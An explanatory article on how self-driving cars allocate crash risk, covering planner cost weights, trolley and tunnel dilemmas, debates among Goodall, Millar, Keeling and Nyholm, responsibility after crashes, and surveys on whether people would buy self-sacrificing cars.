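# Self-driving cars and life-and-death decisions: trolley-style dilemmas, whose moral preferences count, and joint decisions by several vehicles

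## How a self-driving car comes to decide who bears a risk

In a self-driving car, software does all the driving, at least within set conditions such as a mapped part of a city. The driver-assistance systems in many new cars also steer and brake, but they need a person to watch the road and take over. If a self-driving car crashes, its software will have influenced who gets hurt, through the speed it chose, the room it left a cyclist, or a decision to brake rather than swerve. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to make such choices and who should make them. Much of their argument concerns the unavoidable-crash dilemma, in which every available manoeuvre harms someone and the manoeuvres harm different people.

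The best-known self-driving cars are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. At the end of October 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities, listed 15 more as next, and planned to add London and Tokyo, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Two weeks earlier, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that it had opened its service to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Tesla runs cars without a supervisor on board in several cities in Texas and Florida. The Chinese company Baidu was present in 30 cities by October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. That count seems to include test sites, since Baidu sells driverless rides in Dubai but is still testing in London and Hong Kong. In Yizhuang, a district of Beijing, rides with an empty driver's seat have become common, according to Global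 Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). These fleets, each made up of many self-driving cars run by one operator on the same software, have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Even a very good safety record would not settle who should bear the remaining risk.

### Perceiving, predicting, planning

The driving software repeats three steps several times a second, called perception, prediction and planning. In the perception step, a program turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist". The label is always somewhat uncertain. In the prediction step, the software gives each moving object a few possible paths over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. For example, a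 woman standing at the kerb will probably stay there, but might have a 2% chance of stepping out. In the planning step, a trajectory planner generates many possible paths for the car, scores them and picks one, which the car follows until the next round.

In a simple planner the score is a weighted sum of things to avoid:

cost = *a* × (risk of collision) + *b* × (delay) + *c* × (discomfort)

The car takes the path with the lowest weighted total of collision risk and delay. Risk means the severity of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of killing someone can outweigh a large chance of denting a door. Choosing the weights involves ethical judgments. If the weight on collision risk, *a*, is large compared with the weight on delay, *b*, the car slows down for a woman at the kerb and its passengers arrive later. If the engineers give separate weights to the risk for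 people inside the car and the risk for people outside, the ratio between those weights determines whose safety comes first.

A self-driving car decides who bears a risk even in ordinary driving. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, pointed out that a car allocates risk whenever it chooses how fast to take a curve or crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room. It has to settle how much risk is acceptable, and then how to divide that risk among the people nearby. In an emergency, it has to make the same decisions with less time and worse options.

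### Why a faultless car can still crash

In real self-driving cars, hardware fails, software has bugs, sensors misidentify objects, and a program can classify a pedestrian correctly but wrongly predict whether she is about to cross. Even a car without these faults would need distance to stop.

Goodall says a passenger car can stop from 100 km/h in three seconds, while a loaded articulated lorry needs eight. If both brake evenly, their average speed while stopping is half their initial speed, or 13.9 metres per second, so the car travels about 42 metres and the lorry about 111. So if the lorry is less than about 70 metres behind the car and both brake hard at the same instant, the lorry will hit the car unless one of them steers away, even if the car's own brakes and sensors are perfect.

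Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at 50 km/h the car needs a little over 10 metres, a quarter of what it needs at 100 km/h. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, the car will hit the child at about 36 km/h even if it brakes immediately at full force. To be sure of stopping in time, it would have to pass the van, and every other parked van on the street, at under 35 km/h. Whether it should drive that slowly depends on how much delay passengers should accept to protect people nobody can see, and the planner's choice of speed sets that trade-off before the child appears.

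In robotics, an inevitable collision state is a combination of place, time and motion from which every possible movement leads to a crash. Goodall reports that researchers accept that a car on a public road can make such states less likely but cannot rule them out. Other drivers are a large part of the reason. Some approach a stationary queue at high speed and move into a turning lane at the last moment. From the last car in the queue, this looks exactly like the start of a rear-end collision. A self-driving car required to guarantee safety would have to move suddenly out of the way many times a day, which would itself be dangerous.

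Taking human drivers off the road would be slow and would not remove every hazard. Goodall cites an estimate that replacing 90% of vehicles in the United States would take 30 years even if every new car sold there were self-driving. Pedestrians, cyclists and deer would also remain. In 2000, American vehicles had 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists. Good software would prevent many such crashes, but probably not all.

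### The trolley problem

Moral philosophers had discussed this kind of choice for decades before anyone had to program one. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway tram that will kill five workmen unless its driver steers it on to another track, where it will kill one. She compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases trade one life for five, but most people accept the steering and are appalled by the framing. Foot suggested that a duty not to injure people is stronger than a duty to rescue them. The driver will injure someone on either track and so may choose the smaller injury, whereas the judge would injure one person in order to rescue others. In 1976 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle "the trolley problem" and added a harder case, in which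 the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In surveys, about nine in ten people would divert the trolley, but a majority disapprove of the push. Writers on self-driving cars later replaced the tram with a car, as in the tunnel problem, where the car must hit either a child or the wall of a tunnel.

### Three views of what the car should do

Answers to such cases tend to draw on one of three moral views, which are easier to tell apart in an everyday example than in a tram dilemma. A self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches from the front. The self-driving car can squeeze past within its lane or pull out over the centre line. Suppose, with invented figures, that squeezing past exposes the cyclist to a risk of 10 and nobody else to any risk. Pulling out cuts the cyclist's risk to 4 but exposes the self-driving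 car's passengers to a risk of 4 and the people in the oncoming car to a risk of 3.

One view, utilitarianism applied to driving, is that the car should minimise total harm. It favours squeezing past, because 10 is less than 11, and it appeals to engineers because a computer can do the sum. An early ethics program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, did little more than multiply the intensity of each good or bad effect by its duration and its probability. The difficulty is deciding what to count. Measuring harm by the money a crash costs would penalise people for taking precautions. Goodall observes that, by this measure, a car forced to hit one of two motorcyclists should hit the one wearing a helmet, who is less likely to suffer an expensive brain injury. If it must hit one of two cars, it should hit the one with the better safety rating.

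The second view, which philosophers call deontological, starts from duties and rights. It holds that we may not do certain things to a person, even to reduce the total harm. In the example, one duty might forbid entering the oncoming lane, and another might forbid passing a cyclist closer than a fixed distance. If both hold, the car must wait behind the bicycle. Minimising harm would also recommend waiting, unless delay counts as a harm, as it generally does in planners' calculations. Rules of this kind protect individuals, but a computer applies them literally. Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being. Goodall imagines a car that obeys it by refusing to brake before a collision, because braking would itself give the passengers whiplash.

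On the third view, the car should distribute risk fairly. This view favours pulling out, because nobody then bears a risk above 4, although the total risk is higher. Fairness can also mean, for example, limiting how much risk anyone bears, or giving a larger share of the risk to the people who chose to make the journey and benefit from it. The same concern arises for traffic as a whole. If self-driving cars reduced deaths overall but more cyclists died, many people would object, and the lower total would not resolve their objection.

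The three can work together. Goodall, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, notes that radiation protection already combines them. An exposure needs a justification, total exposure should be as low as is reasonable, and no individual may exceed a dose limit. Goodall expects self-driving cars to need a similar mixture.

### A rule written in advance

A driver who swerves to avoid a dog and hits a lamp post has perhaps a second to react. Most people would call the swerve a reflex and would be slow to blame the driver, even if it turned out badly. A programmer who decides how a car should respond to dogs has months, can ask colleagues and lawyers, and decides for all of the company's cars. The decision is more like a policy than a single act, and other people can read it, test it and object to it before anyone gets hurt. Engineers on Google's early self-driving project discussed what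 the car should do if a cat, a deer or a child ran into the road.

A self-driving car can't rely on a human to make the hard decisions. Many robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, and where there is somebody, that person has too little time to respond and may not be watching the road. Goodall cites road-design guidance that allows a driver 200 to 400 metres, or 7 to 14 seconds at 100 km/h, to notice and respond to something unusual. The radar of 2014 could detect objects about 9 seconds ahead. On a test track, a quarter of the people using an automated driving mode were reading, even with a researcher in the car.

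Goodall argues that programming a car to obey the law is not enough, using an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A branch has fallen across the lane and the road ahead is empty. A sensible person would cross the double line to drive round it, while a car that strictly follows the law would wait until someone cleared the branch away. Legislators could add an exception, but then they would have to define "obstruction" and "safe" for a machine that cannot identify objects with complete certainty.

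Human drivers also make some moral choices with plenty of time to think, such as whether to speed, so the contrast between them and self-driving cars is easy to overstate. Companies now train much of the cars' software on recordings of human driving, and it may contain no explicit rule that ranks a passenger above a pedestrian. People still decide beforehand who bears a risk, though less visibly, when they choose the recordings, penalise some errors more heavily than others in training, and decide which test results are good enough for release.

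### Responsible, liable, accountable

After a crash, the question "who is responsible?" can mean at least three things. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and normally requires that the person could have known what might happen and could have acted differently. Legal liability concerns who must pay or face punishment under local law. Accountability means having to explain an outcome and answer for it to someone entitled to ask, such as a regulator or the victim's family.

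Legal liability and moral blame can easily occur separately. If a man runs across the road against a red light and a robotaxi hits him, a court may well find that the operator owes him nothing. But the designers may still have done something wrong if the next lane was empty and the planner did not use it because they gave no weight to people who break the rules. Goodall argues that the absence of liability does not show that a car behaved ethically, and that a car should protect even those who are at fault. Conversely, under some product-liability laws a manufacturer must pay for a defect that no reasonable engineer could have found, even though nobody deserves blame. In either case a regulator may demand the car's records and an explanation of why it acted as it did.

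All three usually fall on the same person when a human is driving, but with a robotaxi they may fall on different people, including the engineer who set a weight, the managers who released the software and the officials who gave the permit.

### Three meanings of collective choice

The discussion so far has been about one car in one situation. Much of the debate, however, concerns choices that are collective in one of three quite different senses.

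People can vote on a rule for cars to follow, well before any crash. A city might ask its residents whether robotaxis should accept a slightly higher risk to their passengers to lower the risk to pedestrians, and then require operators to program the winning answer into their cars. A vote needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision.

Vehicles can decide jointly. Two self-driving cars are side by side on a motorway when a crate falls off a lorry in front of one of them. The cars exchange radio messages, and the car with the clear lane brakes to open a gap while the other moves into it. Neither manoeuvre would have helped much alone. Engineers call radio links between vehicles, or between vehicles and roadside equipment, vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X). The cars choose one combined manoeuvre for one emergency, and no member of the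 public takes part in the choice.

Many vehicles can also follow the same rule without voting or exchanging messages. Suppose an operator sets its cars to leave a gap of 1 metre, rather than 1.5, when overtaking cyclists. On a single trip the difference hardly matters. But Waymo alone was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to company figures cited in Hong. At that scale, one setting can shift risk on to cyclists across a whole city, even though no car faced a dilemma and nobody chose the overall pattern.

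## The tunnel problem and the dispute over the trolley comparison

In June 2014 Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, published one of the best-known car versions of the trolley problem on Robohub. In *An ethical dilemma*, he asks readers to imagine riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, close to the entrance of a narrow tunnel. A child runs out to cross, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can carry on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. These are the only options, and both outcomes are certain.

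### Who should decide

Most discussions of the tunnel problem are about what the car should do, but Millar was more interested in who should decide. Although designers have to program the car to do something, Millar argues that technical ability does not give them the moral authority to choose. For the passenger, the tunnel is an end-of-life decision, and it is settled practice in medicine that patients make such decisions themselves, including whether to have chemotherapy or be resuscitated. A doctor who overrides them is being paternalistic, and Millar thinks the same of a designer who imposes one answer on every passenger when the question has no correct answer. Millar considers a range of choices reasonable: a very old passenger might always give up her life for a child, an animal lover might hit the wall to spare a deer, and most people might refuse to swerve.

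Millar proposes that designers identify the settings that impose a moral view on users, but ask users only about the serious ones. Doctors similarly seek explicit consent only when a decision is serious enough.

The medical analogy is imperfect, however, because a patient who declines chemotherapy risks only her own life, whereas a passenger who tells the car to go straight on decides that the child will die, without the child's consent. Respect for autonomy gives the passenger a good claim to choose hitting the wall, but a much weaker claim to choose hitting the child. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, add two practical objections. Everyone else would still have to agree to a rule that lets owners choose, and cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate and so less safe. When Robohub polled its readers, 44% wanted the passenger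 to decide, 33% preferred lawmakers and only 12% chose the designer or manufacturer. These readers are not a representative sample of the public, but few of them thought the matter purely technical.

### Ranking injuries and choosing targets

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, explains that software cannot avoid such questions because it has to rank injuries when every path may injure someone. In Goodall's example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids injury only in the unlikely event that the bus swings back. Otherwise the vehicles collide at an offset, which is more dangerous than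 a head-on crash.

To compare the paths, the car could multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results for each path. Goodall considers the probabilities the harder part technically, but the severities harder morally. Someone has to put deaths, injuries and damage on one scale and decide which facts about people may affect the ratings. According to crash statistics that Goodall cites, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age in the same collision, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that could recognise faces might save lives on average by steering towards sober young men. Goodall expects many people would find this disturbing.

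Goodall therefore proposed developing crash software in three phases. In phase one, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on public rules: an injury is better than a death, damage to property is better than an injury, and vulnerable road users come first. A safety score would decide between options that the rules ranked equally. Where the rules conflicted or did not cover the situation, the car would brake and take evasive action. In phase two, a neural network would learn from real and simulated crashes that people had scored, without time pressure, as more or less ethical. The phase-one rules would still apply as limits, because a network may learn what people do instead of what they think is right. For example, a driver trying to escape a collision might push an adjacent car into oncoming traffic. A manufacturer could also hide a bias towards its own customers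 inside a network, where only long-term crash statistics would reveal it. In phase three, the software would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language, so that engineers could find and correct mistakes.

The phase one rules already seem to resolve the tunnel problem. The child is the vulnerable road user, so the car steers into the wall. But a committee would then have made the decision that Millar wanted to leave to the passenger.

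Patrick Lin wrote in the handbook *Autonomes Fahren* (2015) that a program that prefers to hit one kind of object over another closely resembles a targeting algorithm, in something like the military sense. If the targets are Volvos and helmeted motorcyclists, buyers might avoid safe brands and riders might stop wearing helmets. An engineer could instead target riders without helmets on the ground that they were reckless, but that would mean judging what people deserve instead of minimising harm. Lin's comparison fits rules that single out a type of person or vehicle, including one that always sacrifices the passenger. It fits less well when a car simply brakes in its lane and hits whatever is there.

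### Too rare to matter

The car industry often replies that nothing like the tunnel problem will happen on a real road. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) reports and answers a more careful version of this reply from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. He argues that a dilemma requires a car that cannot avoid a crash but can still choose what to hit. A car going slowly enough to choose will seldom be in a situation where somebody must die, and one going fast enough to kill somebody either way will probably lack the control to choose.

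Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further and argues from vehicle dynamics that an emergency stop is always the best response. Goodall's crash paper, however, states that braking and swerving together is often more effective at highway speeds. A rough calculation shows how much depends on speed. From 100 km/h, a car needs about 42 metres to stop. If its tyres grip as well sideways, it can move 2 metres to the side while travelling only about 18 metres forward. At 30 km/h, it needs less than 4 metres to stop but more than 5 to move the same distance sideways. Real cars take longer to change direction and may skid, so the advantage of swerving is smaller than these figures suggest.

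Swerving onto an empty road poses no dilemma, but in the tunnel the choice is between hitting a child and hitting a wall. Although braking in a straight line takes off the most speed before impact, the child has no seat belt or airbag, so hitting the child at a lower speed could still be deadlier than hitting the wall at a higher one. It is therefore doubtful that braking this way is always best for everyone overall, though it may well be the best simple rule.

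A rule of always braking is itself an answer to the moral question. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, observe that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable crash, whether or not anyone explicitly programmed the reaction. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that braking does not avoid the question in regular traffic either. Even very rare situations should occur steadily, because Americans drive 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, according to a figure Goodall cites.

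Keeling replies that invented dilemmas, however rarely they occur, can isolate one morally relevant feature and show whether it matters. He compares them to the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts fairly well how real gases behave. He applies this method to the claim by three critics of trolley cases that avoiding harm should be a car's main safety goal. If harm were all that counted, a surgeon should kill one healthy patient to give organs to five others, which almost everyone rejects.

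Keeling also offers a road version. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case the motorcycle will hit the crowd and kill people, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If so, the difference between killing people and letting them die matters, even if no car ever faces this situation. The argument depends on that judgement about the case. A reader who thinks the car should save the crowd will draw the opposite conclusion, but that reader is also using an invented case to find out what matters.

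### Outcomes that nobody knows in advance

Nyholm and Smids put more weight on uncertainty. In their example, a heavy lorry swings into the path of a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by mounting the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. Described like that, it is a trolley case, but a real car would not know what the lorry was carrying, how slippery the road was or whether the man would jump clear. The lorry driver might also brake half a second before the impact, making the crash much less severe. Many people who would reject a manoeuvre that was certain to kill the man might accept one with a 10% or a 1% chance of killing him. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk differs in kind from choosing between known outcomes.

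*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) bases a similar objection on the mathematics of planning. Roff expected self-driving cars to rely on partially observable Markov decision processes. The car never knows the exact state of the road, so it assigns probabilities to possible states. It takes the action with the best expected reward, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones, then observes what happened, updates its probabilities and chooses again. On this model, the car makes a series of choices rather than a single one like pulling a switch. It would also need to learn from hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas, and the engineers would have to label the right answers in advance.

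Adding probabilities changes the tunnel problem. Suppose the child may scramble away, the passenger has an airbag, and the car has a third option: steering as far as it can without touching the wall. The figures are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Child's risk of death | Passenger's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 30% | 0% |
| Brake and steer close to the wall | 15% | 1% |
| Brake and swerve into the wall | 2% | 5% |

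In Millar's version, a car that valued both lives equally had no reason to prefer either option. In this version, the same car swerves to the wall, because the expected number of deaths is 0.07 there, compared with 0.16 close to the wall and 0.30 in the lane. A passenger who would refuse to die for a stranger's child might well accept a 5% risk of dying. The best choice also depends on how certain it is that the shape on the road is a child. If the car's system gives only a 10% probability that it is a child and not an empty sack, driving close to the wall has the lowest expected deaths, at 0.025, compared with 0.030 in the lane and 0.052 at the wall.

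The probabilities do not determine how much the passenger's life should count relative to the child's, and no sensor can measure it. If the designers count the passenger's life between 3.25 and 15 times as heavily as the child's, the car steers close to the wall. Above 15 times, it stays in its lane. The answer in Millar's version also depended on the ratio between the two weights. The car hit the child if the ratio was above 1 and the wall if it was below 1.

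Keeling's main reply draws on standard decision theory, in which an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, as a planner does with harms. Keeling argues that trolley cases help with the values, while sensors and statistics supply the probabilities. Roff's point about labelling gives Keeling some support, since engineers who must specify the right answer before training need a source for it. But she doubts that trolley cases can provide it, because philosophers have never agreed about them and people's choices in experiments are inconsistent.

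Keeling's division is less clear-cut than it looks. Multiplying by probability treats a 5% risk of death as one-twentieth as bad as certain death, and people may reasonably disagree. They may also think it wrong to expose someone to a risk without consent, even if no harm results. Keeling acknowledges that reasoning across uncertain outcomes is a further problem. By 2016, Goodall had turned from trolley cases to risk management, and suggested that the value placed on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain. Goodall's everyday example was a car stuck behind a lorry that hides the traffic lights. Changing lanes would give the car a better view, but with a small risk of hitting a vehicle its sensors had missed. Unlike a trolley case, risk management can handle that decision, but somebody must still judge how bad each outcome would be.

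### A policy written by many people

The bystander at the switch decides alone and knows almost nothing about the people on the tracks. Nyholm and Smids point out that a rule for crashes is written in advance, and that engineers, lawyers, manufacturers, risk experts and ordinary citizens should negotiate it together. They can consider anything they think relevant, including moral and legal responsibility. Philosophy teachers usually tell students to ignore such questions in the trolley case, such as whether the bystander would go to prison. Nyholm and Smids quote the philosopher Allen Wood, who remarks that a real railway would keep bystanders away from the switch and prosecute anyone who touched it.

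Nyholm and Smids mention that minimising expected deaths may be a more suitable aim for a policy than for judging a driver who had a second to react. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, uses the same contrast to reach an almost opposite result. Lawlor argues that even if a bystander should divert the trolley, a self-driving car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving would put others at risk, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road. On this view, the answer in the version of the tunnel problem with probabilities depends on whether the passenger counts as one of those others.

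Defenders of the comparison can reply that trolley cases do not have to involve split-second choices. In 1996 the American philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a driverless ambulance that somebody had to program beforehand, either always to rush patients to hospital, even if it hit pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. Keeling adds that the considerations trolley cases reveal still matter when there are others to weigh. If it matters whether a car kills someone or lets someone die, it still matters when a committee makes the decision and must also consider liability.

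Keeling concedes more about how to use the results. Some philosophers have written algorithms that take a dilemma as input and return the permitted manoeuvres. Keeling agrees with Himmelreich that these are unworkable, because a car does not know enough about the people involved and because much driving software learns from examples instead of following explicit rules. He compares moral principles with the utilitarian's standard of right action, which can explain why an act is right without being the method people use to decide. On his view, engineers can consult the principles when they choose training data or test the results, and the car itself never has to reason about trolley cases.

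### Victims who are not equally innocent

Philosophers usually stipulate that nobody in a trolley case is to blame for the danger, but on roads somebody often is. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen both consider this difference important. If one person's recklessness creates an emergency, it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk. Kamm also complains that many car dilemmas fail to isolate the questions that trolley cases were designed to answer.

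If the tunnel problem involved an adult who steps into the road for a bet instead of a child, the adult would be at fault. The risks in the table would stay the same, but many people would now want the passenger's safety to count for more. According to Nyholm, Hübner and White think the early trolley literature is useful here because Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson were already trying to explain what separates people involved in a danger from people outside it.

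Fault is hard to apply in practice because a car has only a fraction of a second to act and cannot tell someone acting on a bet from someone having a heart attack. The British philosopher John Harris objects to cars that in effect punish people with death, a matter he would leave to slow legal and moral deliberation. A more modest way to take fault into account is to protect bystanders from danger that others create, without steering towards those who created it. A car could then be programmed not to mount a pavement to avoid a speeding lorry, and would not have to assess anyone's character.

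### A moral answer or a political one

Himmelreich's remaining objection is that trolley cases are about what each of us thinks is right, whereas a society whose members disagree needs rules they can all live with. In a magazine article, Himmelreich writes that extreme cases are a distraction and that the hard questions arise in mundane situations such as crosswalks. These questions concern everyone in a city, so the city has to agree on the answers. Roff shares the worry about distraction and asks instead whether delivery by self-driving car will mostly serve people who already live near good shops, and whether cities will fence pedestrians off the streets to make room for the cars.

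Keeling agrees that the rules for cars need broad acceptance but denies that this is enough. Laws against theft and murder have public support, but they also rest partly on moral arguments. If a majority wanted cars to follow an immoral principle, there would be a moral reason to refuse. Keeling also criticises the idea of computing the rules by aggregating everybody's preferences. Himmelreich, however, used "social choice" to mean public deliberation that ends in terms people with different moral starting points can accept. As Nyholm notes, Himmelreich did not mean aggregation, so Keeling's criticism only partly applies to his view.

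The two positions are closer than they sound. In the tunnel case, moral argument might rule out counting a passenger's life fifteen times as heavily as a child's. It is much less likely to establish whether the right ratio is 1 or 2, and a society may have to settle that by some fair procedure. Nyholm was at first sceptical of the comparison with trolley cases but now holds that it is worth making alongside other methods, because even where it fails, it shows what matters in real crashes.

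At the Paris motor show in 2016, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first. After a public outcry, he said that his remarks had been taken out of context, and Mercedes left it to others to decide whom the cars should protect.

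## Surveys on self-sacrificing cars: approving the rule but not buying the car

The public objected when Mercedes said it would put passengers first, but passengers are also the people who buy Mercedes cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys, run between June and November 2015, on whether people want to own the kind of car they consider moral. *Science* published the final version in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces it with explanatory notes.

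The 1,928 participants all lived in the United States and earned 25 cents each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers acknowledge that these participants may not represent the American population. Each survey ended with an easy question, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong, typically about 10% of participants.

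### Praise for the rule, reluctance to buy

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that had to kill either its only passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. Participants also rated how manufacturers should program cars, on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85. For how manufacturers would actually program them, the median was 70.

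The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians, until it was about as high as in the first survey.

The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, alone or with a co-worker or a family member. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) asks language models a version of these questions set on a bridge. The respondent and a relative are in the car when twenty pedestrians appear ahead, and the car can either hit them or crash through a barrier into the river. In the 2015 survey, adding a relative made the sacrifice seem less moral to participants, but their average rating was still between 54 and 66 out of 100. They were much less willing to buy such a car. The median likelihood of buying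 was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 for one that would protect them.

In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several crash algorithms. They did this three times, to rate how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy it. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use by others, but only 33 for purchase. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three. Participants therefore accepted sacrificing one person to save ten, and hesitated mainly when they might be that person.

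### Each buyer's safety and everyone's safety

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone would be better off if all cooperated. In an example with invented figures, everyone in a country owns a car and also walks. Each year, every owner has a one-in-a-million chance of riding alone in a car that must kill either its passenger or five pedestrians. Since each of these crashes involves five pedestrians, everyone also has a five-in-a-million chance of being one of them. The table gives a buyer's yearly risk of death, in millionths.

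| | All other cars sacrifice the passenger | All other cars protect the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's car sacrifices the passenger | 1 | 6 |
| Buyer's car protects the passenger | 0 | 5 |

A self-protective car lowers the buyer's risk by 1, whatever other people drive. But if everybody buys one for that reason, they all face a risk of 5, when they could all have faced a risk of 1.

The dilemma in this form needs more pedestrians than passengers. If each crash involved one of each, everyone's risk would be 1 whether all cars sacrificed their passengers or none did, and self-sacrifice would not reduce deaths. Most collisions that kill pedestrians involve only one pedestrian, so the surveys' groups of ten are unusual. But even with one passenger and one pedestrian, the dilemma returns when the outcomes are uncertain. In the tunnel problem, the invented risks were 5% for the passenger if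 the car hits the wall and 30% for the child if it stays in the lane. With those risks, everyone is safer if all cars choose the wall, but each buyer is safer in a car that stays in the lane.

### How a safety rule could cost lives

Governments often deal with such dilemmas by making cooperation compulsory, as when schools require vaccinations. In the fifth survey, 376 people considered a human driver or a car's software that could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. The median rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 70, with little difference between human and software. Participants were more willing to legally require the sacrifice from software than from human drivers, but average support for a legal requirement was below the midpoint in every version. It was highest when software saved ten people, somewhere between 33 and 46 out of 100.

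The sixth survey asked 393 people about buying a car under such a law. Some imagined riding alone, others with a relative or their own child. Even those who imagined riding alone rated government regulation at only 36 to 48 on average. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it.

The researchers concluded that regulation might be necessary but could also be counterproductive. If it put buyers off, people would go on driving themselves, and the extra crashes could kill more people than the rule saved. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. For example, if human drivers killed 10,000 people a year in some country, switching to self-driving cars reduced that to 1,000, and a self-sacrifice rule saved 50 of those 1,000, then delaying the switch by one year would cause 9,000 extra deaths. The rule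 would take 180 years to save that many people. A commentator quoted by Science News similarly predicted that accidents would fall even if every self-driving car protected its passengers, because the cars would not speed, drive drunk or text.

The argument depends on buyers rejecting a much safer car because of a danger they will almost certainly never meet. Bonnefon and colleagues think they might, because such crashes are vivid and would attract a lot of publicity. They also warn that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects public feeling about a very new issue and may not last.

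### What people say they would buy

Later surveys have mostly confirmed that people morally approve of self-sacrificing cars. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports a 2023 online study by Joo and Kim in which participants rated casualty-minimising algorithms as more ethical and better for society than passenger-protecting ones. The evidence on whether people would buy such cars is more divided. Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, found that people in Japan also tended not to want "moral" cars, and that how credible they considered self-driving cars was a critical factor.

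Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, got a different result in South Korea. They asked 1,032 people to choose between hypothetical cars and inferred from the choices how much each feature mattered. The cars differed in whether they protected the driver or pedestrians, who was responsible for an accident, the yearly probability of an accident, whether the algorithm was personalised, and price. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on choices. A lower accident probability made cars considerably more attractive, as did making manufacturers or software developers responsible instead of drivers. Opposite preferences may have cancelled out in the average, since men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to favour cars that protect the driver. Still, the finding weakens the case that a rule about whom to protect would be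 enough to put buyers off.

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, question the 2016 result more directly. They point out that the earlier scenarios cast respondents only as passengers, although everyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian. In the first of three experiments, each with 300 people, participants divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and one that would stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. Those who imagined themselves only as the passenger put about £10,000 more into the self-protective car than into the other. Those who read that they could be the passenger or one of the pedestrians put about £30,000 more into the self-sacrificing car. A second experiment produced the same reversal, with gaps of about £6,000 and £28,000.

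In the third experiment, participants said how willing they were to buy and to ride in each car, and the preference reversed in the same way. Contrary to part of the 2016 findings, participants who imagined themselves only as passengers, with a relative beside them, judged the self-protective car more moral.

These results are weaker evidence against the social dilemma than they first appear. In the payoff table, a buyer's own car affects only the buyer's risk as a passenger, because the buyer's risk as a pedestrian comes from other people's cars. Someone who imagines being hit by the car they are pricing is in effect choosing a rule for all cars, and so comparing a risk of 1 with a risk of 5. The experiments therefore suggest more strongly that people might accept a common rule than that they would volunteer to follow it alone. Martin and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that self-sacrificing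 cars need not delay adoption, and recommend that manufacturers present both perspectives in their advertising.

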